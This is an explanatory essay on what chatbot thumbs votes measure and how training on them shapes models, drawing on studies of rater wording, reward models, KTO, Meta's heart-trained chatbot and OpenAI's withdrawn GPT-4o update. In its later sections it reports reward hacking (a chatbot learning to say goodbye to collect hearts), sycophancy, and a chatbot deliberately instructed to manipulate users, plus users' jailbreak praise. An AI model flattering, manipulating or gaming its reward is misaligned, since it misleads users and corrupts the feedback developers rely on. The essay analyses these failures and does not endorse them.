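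The two papers also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it is about. They did not train a model on the repaired answers, so they have not shown that doing so would improve its answers to other users. They also discarded about half of the complaints because they applied only to the person who made them, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A thumbs down from that user would look the same as one given because the recipe left out the pasta.

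### Does a thumbs down tell a developer more than a thumbs up?

Both papers focused on negative feedback, and there is some reason to do the same with votes. A user can easily approve of an answer because they missed its fault, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators often did, while a user who presses thumbs down has at least noticed something they dislike.

Suppose users vote on 1,000 answers, of which 800 are sound and 200 are faulty. They notice half of the faults and press thumbs down on those 100 answers. They also press thumbs down on 40 sound answers for other reasons. Of the 140 answers with a thumbs down, 71 per cent are faulty. Of the 860 with a thumbs up, 12 per cent are faulty. Before any vote, each answer had a 20 per cent chance of being faulty, so a thumbs down changes the estimate much more than a thumbs up does.

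This advantage disappears if users often reject sound answers. If they give a thumbs down to 200 of the 800 sound answers, only a third of the answers with a thumbs down are faulty, compared with 14 per cent of those with a thumbs up. Some researchers seem to have given a thumbs down to an AI reviewer's correct criticisms of their papers.

Positive reactions can also mislead. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. When they read some of these requests, they found users praising a model for complying when it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users gave praise as part of a jailbreak, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules, to encourage it to go further. A developer who trained on this praise as a sign of quality would reward the model for complying with such requests.

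But some praise is very informative. One Google developer wrote, "Thanks, that fixed the build error". A thumbs up from this person would have been better evidence than most thumbs down, because they had already tried the fix.

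## How does the wording of the question change what raters report?

The words beside the thumbs buttons can tell users what to judge, by what standard, and whether to report the result so far or the one they expect. Without those instructions, one user may rate the last answer for its accuracy while another rates the whole conversation for its tone, and both press the same icon. Developers also cannot tell from a thumbs up alone whether the user has already tried a suggested fix, but they could ask.

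### The words beside the buttons

ChatGPT has labelled its icons "Good response" and "Bad response". In *Option to revert my rate to the response like*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to undo such a rating, and other forum users have complained of pressing "Bad response" by accident. The word "response" makes it fairly clear that the vote is about one answer, but "good" could mean true, well written, kind or useful.

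Around the time of the withdrawn GPT-4o update, OpenAI had ChatGPT ask at least some users, "Do you like this personality?" The question is about the chatbot's manner over many answers, so someone who found ChatGPT charming but often wrong could truthfully say yes.

Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a switch called "Rate chats", which lets the owner of an organisation's Claude account decide whether its members can send thumbs votes. The name refers to whole conversations, but Anthropic's privacy policy describes the vote as a rating of one output. The company's wording is therefore inconsistent, though the switch's name probably doesn't affect most users' votes because they never see it.

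Other products use different standards. Gallina's *How to provide feedback like dislike in AskTuring AI* tells users of a small chat product to press thumbs up if they like the answer. Bunch's *How to Give Feedback on AI Advocate* explains that a thumbs up means the answer was helpful and accurate. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, design guidance from Amazon Web Services, treats the thumbs as a report of whether an answer was helpful.

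| Wording | What the user rates | Standard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare thumbs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Good response" (ChatGPT) | One answer | Good in any sense | Not stated |
| "Rate chats" (Claude's settings) | A conversation | Not stated | Not stated |
| "Do you like this personality?" (ChatGPT) | Manner over many answers | Liking | Now |
| "If you like it" (AskTuring) | One answer | Liking | Now |
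| Whether it "was helpful" (Cloudscape) | One answer | Helpfulness | Past |
| "Helpful and accurate" (AI Advocate) | One answer | Both at once | Past |

The questions in the last two rows use the past tense, but users often vote before they know whether an answer was helpful. Those users can only report how helpful they expect it to be.

If a question asks whether an answer was both helpful and accurate, two chatbots that are equally often helpful and equally often accurate can get different shares of thumbs up. Suppose each chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are helpful and 80 are accurate. If the same 80 of the first chatbot's answers are both, users who follow the instruction will give it 80 thumbs up. If none of the second chatbot's answers is both unhelpful and inaccurate, only 60 have both qualities, so it will get 60. A thumbs down also doesn't show which quality was missing.

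A button's label may also differ from its description in the manual. *Provide feedback*, a help page from the game engine maker Unity, says that the buttons labelled "Good Response" and "Bad Response" mark an answer as helpful or unhelpful. A developer who reports these votes as a measure of helpfulness is assuming that users who haven't read the page also took "good" to mean "helpful".

Follow-up questions can make the standard clearer, but companies don't always ask them of every user. Cloudscape recommends showing a box with a question and a list of reasons after a thumbs down. Users who press thumbs up give no reason under this design, so the developer learns what users disliked, such as errors or tone, but not what they liked. If the list allows only one reason, someone who disliked both the errors and the tone has to leave one out.

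### What people take "helpful" to mean

"Helpful" is more specific than "good", but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may still take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

An item from a small survey in one paper shows how raters could understand "helpful" differently. A user in Geneva writes that their elderly parents have started falling and asks where to find information on helping them. The chatbot suggests contacting a senior centre or the local Area Agency on Aging, saying both can help with home safety and transport, and wishes the user the very best. The reply is kind and contains some information, but Area Agencies on Aging are American, so a person in Geneva can't act on the most specific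 part of the advice. A rater who wanted support might call the reply helpful, but one who wanted a telephone number would not.

Suppose everyone votes in this way. The answer gets a positivity rate of 60 per cent in a group where 60 per cent take "helpful" to mean supportive, and 20 per cent in a group where only 20 per cent do. Both groups may want the same things from a chatbot and differ only in what they call helpful, but the developer might conclude that the first group values kindness more and make the chatbot kinder for them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should respond differently to differences in values and differences in interpretation. It may make sense to give people different answers if their values differ, but if they only understand the question differently, the developer should change the question.

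Developers have to find out what raters think the question means, for example by interviewing them. Having people rate the same answer twice doesn't reveal this, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative can give the same rating both times.

It isn't easy to tell when two wordings of a question mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing raters with pairs of equivalent questions, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" They don't treat "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as equivalent, because the second adds completeness as a standard. But by their own account of "helpful", the first pair may not be equivalent either. Many people would call a kind word to a worried son or daughter helpful, but few would say it had assisted them effectively.

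The Geneva item comes close to testing how wording affects ratings of a chatbot answer. People rated how much they liked the answer in one version and how much they preferred it in the other, both on a scale from 1 to 100. "Prefer" is an odd word when there is only one answer, because the rater has to imagine the alternative. But the survey had only 15 participants, and the paper gives no separate result for this pair.

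### Do raters agree with themselves?

Ratings vary even when the wording of the question stays the same, so an effect of wording has to stand out from that variation. Ghafouri and colleagues estimated this variation in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They looked for pairs of nearly identical requests where the same person had scored an answer to each. In 136 of 683 pairs (about 20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

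This figure overstates how often people disagreed with themselves, since only 65 of the 136 pairs involved identical answers. In the others, the different scores may have been justified. The researchers then kept only the 44 pairs with identical answers from the same model. The scores in these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35.

One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no real opinion but had to enter a number. They put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of these, a person asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and scored the neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The reply could seem balanced or evasive,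 depending on what the person was thinking about.

A better question would probably help only in the second kind of case. Asking "Was this reply fair?" or "Did this reply answer your question?" would make clear to the Kanye West rater what to consider, and might produce steadier scores. No wording can get a meaningful score for a greeting from someone who has no opinion about it. But the researchers categorized cases by judging their content, and could not observe what the raters were thinking. They also studied only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

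In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated requests rather than answers, scoring from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to give a helpful reply. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered different only in wording, and compared each person's ratings within each pair. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases.

| Pair of requests | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average rating of each version |
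|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

The last two rows show why it matters whether people change their ratings in the same direction. For the app, more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two versions, but the changes cancelled out, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. More raters would make both averages steadier but would not remove the 15-point gap.

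The reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, though. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful rater might find one more alarming. These pairs also varied the wording of what people rated, while the question about it stayed the same. They show that wording can affect people's judgements, but they don't measure the effect of the wording beside a rating button.

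Ghafouri and colleagues' headline figures for removing inconsistent raters need some care. They report that it changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests and shifted average ratings by about 13 points, but their detailed results give 13.19 points as the gap between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. The 18.6 per cent is hard to trace. In simulations with five raters per request, the majority changed for 17 requests when the raters came from the more consistent half and for 11 when they came from the other half, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts lead to the percentage.

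It is also unclear that the more consistent raters were better. The researchers measured inconsistency within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, as follows:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of their ratings.

A rater who scores every request about self-harm at 90 gets a low inconsistency score, while one who scores a request for instructions at 95 and a worried parent's question about warning signs at 10 gets a high one, despite having read more carefully. Raters with lower inconsistency scores also gave higher harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). This could mean that inconsistent raters are too permissive, as the researchers suspect, or that some permissive raters draw more distinctions.

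### Three questions about the same two paths

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the wording of a question directly, using pairs of short paths taken by their coin-collecting vehicle. It lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught everyone these rules, and then asked each group one of three questions about the paths:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
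- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

An example shows how the answers could differ. Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On path A, it moves three steps the wrong way and picks up two coins. On path B, it moves three steps straight towards the destination and picks up none. Path A has the better immediate outcome, scoring −3 + 2 = −1 against −3 for path B. But path A leaves the vehicle eight moves away, with at most 42 points still to come, while path B leaves it two moves away, with 48. The totals are then 41 and 45. Path B reflects better decision-making because 45 is the best possible total from the start, and path A falls four points short of it.

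The researchers compared people's answers with the predictions of the regret model and of the more common total-reward model. Both use the rule

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))),

where s is the score that people are supposed to go by. If s is the number of points collected on the path, the difference in the example is 2, and the rule predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. If s is minus the number of points wasted, the difference is −4, and the prediction is about 2 per cent. These percentages assume that one point counts as one unit in the formula, a scale that the researchers adjusted to fit the data. They then checked whether each reworded question made people's answers more probable under the model it was designed for.

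Asking about immediate outcomes changed participants' answers, although the effect was small (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making moved answers slightly in the intended direction, but this could easily have been chance. One likely reason is that people who heard the neutral question already tended to judge the decisions behind a path, so the new wording had little left to change. If so, these participants already took "prefer" to mean something closer to good decision-making than to points collected, and the word was not neutral for them.

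Each group had only nine people. The statistical test compared individual answers rather than each person's average, so one or two unusual participants could have influenced the result more than the p-value reflects.

In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place on the grid, so a sensible decision to enter one could leave the vehicle further from its destination. One group was again asked the question about decision-making. Another was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. Neither question significantly shifted answers in the intended direction. The "start with" question instead significantly shifted answers towards the model of good decision-making.

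This unplanned effect may be the most useful result for anyone who writes rating questions for a chatbot, because it occurred even though the researchers chose their words carefully and knew exactly what they wanted people to judge. A developer who replaces "good" with "helpful" can't assume that votes will change in the way the words' definitions suggest.

Showing people the relevant score for each path, or training them to calculate it, had a clearer effect than changing the wording. Both measures moved answers towards the target (p < 0.01). Chatbot users get no such training, so the small effect of wording alone is the better guide to what a new label could do. The comparison is still loose, because these participants compared two vehicle paths under rules they had just learned, whereas a chatbot user may be reacting to criticism of their own cover letter.

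### Happier, chosen, liked and respected

Research on life choices has compared two of the three readings of a thumbs vote more directly. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options, such as a better-paid job that left less time for sleep and a worse-paid job that left more. They asked respondents which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

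The answers usually matched, but the differences were systematic. Even after the researchers controlled for predicted happiness, people's expectations about things such as their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and their family's happiness helped explain what they would choose. So a question about happiness and a question about choice may often produce the same vote, and the exceptions will tend to be cases where something besides pleasure is at stake, as with the job applicant and the blunt list of faults. However, the survey choices were hypothetical and concerned whole ways of living, so we can't tell from the study how often the two questions would produce different votes on an answer that takes a minute to read.

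In *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco showed people a news site's comment section with differently labelled buttons. People were more willing to click "Respect" than "Like" on comments from the other side of politics. This makes sense, because someone can respect an argument without liking its conclusion.

The blunt list might likewise get more thumbs up with a "Respect" button than with a "Like" button. But readers of a comment section are judging other people, often in public, and may click partly to show what kind of person they are. A chatbot user rates a machine's answer in private, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to respect that answer.

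### Enjoyable, helpful or balanced?

Researchers can also ask the same people several questions about the same chatbot and see whether the answers differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About two-thirds of them talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The rest read cards instead.

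In both versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as getting the participant to support a policy. The researchers told it to use manipulative techniques in one version, including appeals to fear and guilt, and not to deceive anyone in the other. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements including "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot", "Overall, I found the AI chatbot to be helpful", and one that said it had given a balanced and objective perspective.

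| Topic and version | Enjoyed | Helpful | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, not told to manipulate | 2.90 | 2.71 | 2.48 |
| Health, told to manipulate | 3.21 | 3.16 | 2.64 |
| Finance, not told to manipulate | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.56 |
| Finance, told to manipulate | 3.97 | 4.06 | 3.47 |
| Policy, not told to manipulate | 4.08 | 4.25 | 3.70 |
| Policy, told to manipulate | 4.09 | 4.24 | 3.50 |

Average enjoyment and average helpfulness were always within 0.2 points of each other, while both varied by more than a point between topics. A developer comparing topics would have drawn the same conclusion from either question. Participants did score other statements differently. In the first row, they rated the chatbot 4.03 for being easy to understand but only 2.71 for being helpful.

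Similar average scores for enjoyment and helpfulness don't show that each person scored the two similarly. If half the participants scored the conversation 5 for enjoyment and 3 for helpfulness, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 4. The wording would then change each person's score by two points without changing the average. Participants also had little reason to distinguish enjoyment from helpfulness, since a pleasant talk about rail policy may be all the help they wanted. Someone with a job application due tomorrow has more at stake, and may be more likely to score the two differently.

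On public policy, instructing the chatbot to manipulate raised the share of its messages containing a manipulative technique from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent, as judged by a language model. Ratings of enjoyment and helpfulness barely changed, but the rating for balance fell from 3.70 to 3.50. That drop is small but, with nearly 1,200 people in each group, hard to attribute to chance. On finance, the version instructed to manipulate scored higher for helpfulness and lower for balance than the version without that instruction.

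A developer who asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have had no reason to worry about the manipulative version, and would have preferred it on two of the three topics. Asking about balance would have given a slight warning on finance and policy, but not on health, where the manipulative version scored higher on that question too. The health chatbot was unpopular in general, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution on medical topics made it dull and repetitive. Raters may have found a version that pushed harder more pleasant to talk to.

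All these ratings cover whole conversations of at least five exchanges. Participants gave them after deciding whether to do things such as sign a petition or give up part of their payment, and those decisions may have affected how they saw the chatbot. A vote on one answer comes before the rest of the conversation and any such decision.

### Five questions about the cover letter

None of these studies varied the wording beside the thumbs on a chatbot's answer, so the table below contains predictions. Both stung applicants from the cover-letter example expect the blunt list to improve their letters, but only one would choose it over kind words. The table shows how each would vote immediately if they read the question and answered it literally.

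| Question beside the thumbs | Applicant who would choose the list | Applicant who would choose kind words |
|---|---|---|
| Did you enjoy reading this answer? | Thumbs down | Thumbs down |
| Would you choose this answer over a more flattering one? | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| Do you expect this answer to improve your letter? | Thumbs up | Thumbs up |
| Was this answer helpful? | Thumbs up if "helpful" means informative or actionable, thumbs down if it means supportive | The same |
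| Has this answer improved your letter? | Too early to vote | Too early to vote |

The first three questions correspond to momentary affect, decision utility and the forecast of usefulness. Each gets a different pair of votes from the two applicants, so in principle a developer could tell the readings apart by showing different questions to different users. "Was this answer helpful?" is closer to what companies use, and its votes are the hardest of the five to predict. The last question is about realised usefulness, and an applicant who has to vote will probably answer one of the other questions instead.

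The votes would differ less than the table suggests, because many users won't read the label. Suppose 100 applicants, all like the one who would choose the blunt list, receive it. Seventy-five vote out of habit without reading the question, and 60 per cent of them press thumbs up, which gives 45 positive votes. The other 25 read the question and answer it literally. If the question is about enjoyment, they all press thumbs down and the positivity rate is 45 per cent, but if it is about improving the letter, they all press thumbs up and the rate is 70 per cent.

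The gap between the two wordings is 100 percentage points among people who read the question, but the developer sees a gap of only 25. If only five people in a hundred read it, the gap shrinks to five points. It shrinks further if some readers judge how useful the list will be by how it made them feel, as attribute substitution would predict. A developer who changes the label and sees little change in the votes may conclude that users enjoy the answers they find useful, when most users never noticed the new question.

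## What does a reward model learn from votes that mean different things?

A developer who trains on thumbs votes treats each vote as a correct verdict on the answer. From thousands of votes on cover-letter advice, a reward model can learn how often users press thumbs up for each kind of reply, but not why. When the developer trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores, whatever led users to vote as they did also shapes the chatbot.

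### How a vote becomes a training target

The simplest reward model for votes is a classifier. It takes a conversation and an answer and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that a user who votes will press thumbs up. Training adjusts the classifier to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log p after a thumbs up, and −log(1 − p) after a thumbs down.

If the classifier outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 when the user presses thumbs up and 2.30 when they press thumbs down, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If 48 out of 100 voters press thumbs up for the same answer, the total loss is smallest when the classifier outputs 0.48, so the classifier learns the answer's positivity rate.

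A developer can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

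For each labelled answer, KTO compares the chatbot in training with a frozen copy of the original:

r = log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer under the frozen copy).

An answer that has become twice as likely has an r of about 0.69. The reference point, z₀, is roughly the average r of the chatbot's own answers. KTO then assigns each labelled answer a value:

- for an answer labelled good, λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
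- for an answer labelled bad, λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly it levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad labels count. Training raises the total value, which makes answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely.

When users disagree about an answer, their votes push in opposite directions. If a share q press thumbs up, the net upward push is proportional to λ_D q − λ_U(1 − q). When the two weights λ_D and λ_U are equal, KTO therefore makes an answer more likely if more than half of its votes are thumbs up, and less likely if fewer than half are. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for contradictory preferences between two answers, and they warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

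They recommend adjusting the weights when one label is much more common. If four-fifths of votes are thumbs up, as with Claude, their rule of thumb would make each thumbs down count 2.7 to 4 times as much as a thumbs up. The cut-off would then rise from 50 per cent to between 73 and 80 per cent. This corrects for how often users choose each label, but not for what they mean by it.

In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains on pairwise comparisons. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to a different type of language model, and *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as an alternative to methods that need comparisons.

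But Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test KTO on live thumbs votes. They mostly took existing comparisons and labelled the preferred answer good and the other bad, an assumption they call naive. Someone who prefers a mediocre answer to a terrible one might give both a thumbs down. The tests show that an algorithm can learn well from single labels, but not that real votes are good labels.

Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, so its notion of utility is closest to decision utility. But KTO applies the theory's curve to any label the developer supplies, including a thumbs up from someone who enjoyed being praised, so its name is not evidence of which kind of utility the votes record. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a curve fitted to bets about money almost certainly doesn't match how people judge text.

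### How flattery can win with a minority of the votes

Suppose each vote follows one of the three readings, and let w_k be the share of votes that follow reading k. The positivity rate that a reward model learns is then a weighted sum:

P(up) = Σ w_k × P(up given reading k), where the weights add up to 1.

The table below uses the cover letter example again, but with applicants who don't all react in the same way. The first three columns of numbers are invented chances that an applicant presses thumbs up if they vote by affect, by choice or by forecast. The last two columns give the total for two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order.

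| Answer | Affect | Choice | Forecast | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt list of faults | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Flattering answer | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

With the first set of weights, the blunt list scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.48, well below the flattering answer. With the second set, the blunt list scores slightly higher than the flattering answer. The answers and the applicants' feelings, choices and expectations are the same in both cases, and only the mix of reasons for voting has changed.

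To find where the ranking flips, keep the weight on choice at 0.2 and call the weight on affect a. The weight on the forecast is then 0.8 − a, and the flattering answer's lead is

0.6a − 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × (0.8 − a) = 0.8a − 0.2.

This is zero when a = 0.25, where both answers score 0.58. If slightly more than a quarter of the votes follow affect, the flattering answer scores higher, even though nearly three-quarters follow readings that favour the blunt list.

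Affect has this much influence because the two answers differ by 0.60 in how pleasant applicants find them, but by only 0.20 on each of the other readings. A reading's influence on the ranking is its weight multiplied by the gap between the answers on that reading. So a developer who knew that most users voted by expected usefulness couldn't conclude from that alone that the more useful answer would get the higher score.

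The weights may also differ between answers. An applicant who receives warm praise may vote on impulse, while one who receives criticism may stop to consider whether it is fair. If the first set of weights applies to the flattering answer and the second to the blunt list, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.60. Differences in who votes can distort any positivity rate and would shift these numbers again.

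### Why more votes do not remove the error

With few votes, chance can hide the effect of the weights. If the first set of weights applies and ten people vote on each answer, the blunt list will get more thumbs up than the flattering answer about one time in eight. With a hundred votes on each answer, this will almost never happen. If the developer wants the more useful answer to win, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain.

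More votes make the estimates more precise but don't correct their bias, as with a skewed sample of voters. The estimates converge on 0.48 and 0.68, while the rates for people who vote by forecast are 0.70 and 0.50.

A larger reward model has the same limitation. It might predict votes more accurately by giving warmth more weight for condolence letters than for spreadsheets, but even if it predicted every vote correctly, it would still be predicting a mixture of the different things people mean by their votes.

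Training can make matters worse, because the chatbot can give answers other than the two in the table. If warmer answers score higher, training will favour answers warmer than any that users have voted on. In Liang and colleagues' simulation, shoppers became almost completely satisfied while buying the wrong products, which shows how far a chatbot can raise immediate ratings without becoming useful.

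### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this problem for pairwise comparisons. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or judging standard. Which of the three readings a voter followed is also hidden context.

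Their main theorem is that a standard reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other possible answers. This ranking can differ from one based on the answers' average value to users, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

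Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but the information is extremely valuable to the low-income minority. A reward model trained on comparisons gives higher scores to answers that leave it out.

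Thumbs votes might or might not have the same result. The values in the table below are invented. In this example, 80 per cent of students have high incomes, and a student presses thumbs up if an answer's value exceeds their standard.

| Answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Share who prefer it | Thumbs up if the standard is 5 | Thumbs up if the standard is 5.75 |
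|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the grant | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| With the grant | 5.5 | 10 | 6.4 | 20% | 100% | 20% |

With a standard of 5, high-income students find the grant information slightly tedious but still approve of the answer. Choosing by votes therefore selects the answer with the higher average value, while choosing by comparisons does not. With a standard of 5.75, the same mild boredom leads these students to give a thumbs down, and choosing by votes fails as badly as choosing by comparisons.

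The Borda count theorem therefore does not apply to thumbs votes, since it depends on people comparing answers. But reward models still average over hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained by ordinary least-squares regression on numerical ratings of answers' value learns each answer's average value. When the ratings are 0 or 1, the same calculation gives the average vote, which is the weighted sum from the cover-letter example.

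We can write all three rules as the average, over the hidden contexts, of some function g of the answer's value u:

- for average value, g(u) = u
- for Borda count, g(u) is roughly the share of possible answers that the person values less
- for thumbs votes, g(u) is 1 if u is above the person's standard and 0 if it is below.

The first two come from Siththaranjan and colleagues, and the third extends their formula to the threshold rule. Borda count reduces the influence of very strong reactions, and a thumbs vote removes it.

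They proved that unlimited comparisons can't always reveal average value, and the same is true of votes. Suppose the low-income students valued the grant answer at 5.8 instead of 10. Every vote and every preference in the table would stay the same, but the answer's average value would fall to 5.56, just below that of the answer without the grant. A developer with only the votes could not tell the two situations apart.

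Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when labels have different meanings. They used a public dataset of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer and others the more harmless one. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, with one safe reply and one harmful reply in each pair.

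| Reward model trained on | Preferred the harmful reply | Correctly picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training the model on both sets of labels produced a compromise between helpfulness and safety that nobody had explicitly chosen. Thumbs votes could be harder to deal with because they don't record which question each rater was answering, whereas the researchers here knew.

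A partial remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer, then prefer answers that look acceptable even at the low end. One version of this reduced the share of harmful replies the model preferred from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

Detecting hidden context this way would be difficult with single thumbs votes. If an answer's positivity rate is p, the variance of its votes is p(1 − p). A rate of 60 per cent therefore gives the same variance whether six in ten users firmly approve or every user is undecided and has a 60 per cent chance of pressing thumbs up. Once a reward model has learned the rate, the votes on that answer contain no further sign of hidden context.

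People who know how their feedback will be combined may also misreport it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward this, and so can averaging votes. A user who mildly prefers vegan recipes could press thumbs down on every other recipe, however good, and influence the chatbot more than someone who votes honestly.

### Hearts and farewells at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports the results of training a chatbot at Meta on feedback from a similar button. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They did so for about 0.1 per cent of responses.

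The researchers trained a classifier on a million responses, 100,000 of which had hearts. They labeled every response without a heart 0, so an excellent answer that its reader never marked counted the same as a bad one. This would not happen if a developer trained only on responses rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

The classifier predicted users' behaviour very well. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. But it was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

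The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
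| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain, from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 responses, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gain (p = 0.034) is less certain because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

The word "bye" became more common because users often gave hearts as they ended a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The classifier learned this association, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

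The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving the quality it should measure. Some hearts followed a fourth reading, roughly "thank you, I'm finished", which adds another term to the weighted sum. The reward model will learn from such a reading even if a developer leaves it out of the analysis.

The other changes were mostly in tone. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This suggests that users gave many hearts for emotional tone, though in those conversations a pleasant reply may also be what the user wanted.

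The lower helpfulness scores don't show that users gave hearts to unhelpful answers. The researchers generally found that predicted hearts and helpfulness rose together. Putting more weight on one reward leaves less room to improve the others, so some loss would be likely even if hearts and helpfulness never conflicted. The helpfulness score was also a reward model's prediction of paid annotators' judgements, so it didn't measure whether anyone's problem was solved.

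### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a company training on thumbs votes and regretting the result. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

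OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On 2 May, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on thumbs votes.

The votes were one of several changes, which also involved memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

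This fits the cover-letter example but is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI's two posts don't report how much weight the votes had or compare the update with a version trained without them. Others have described the cause more confidently. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* states that the system learned to optimise for whether an answer immediately pleased the customer, and no longer for whether it helped.

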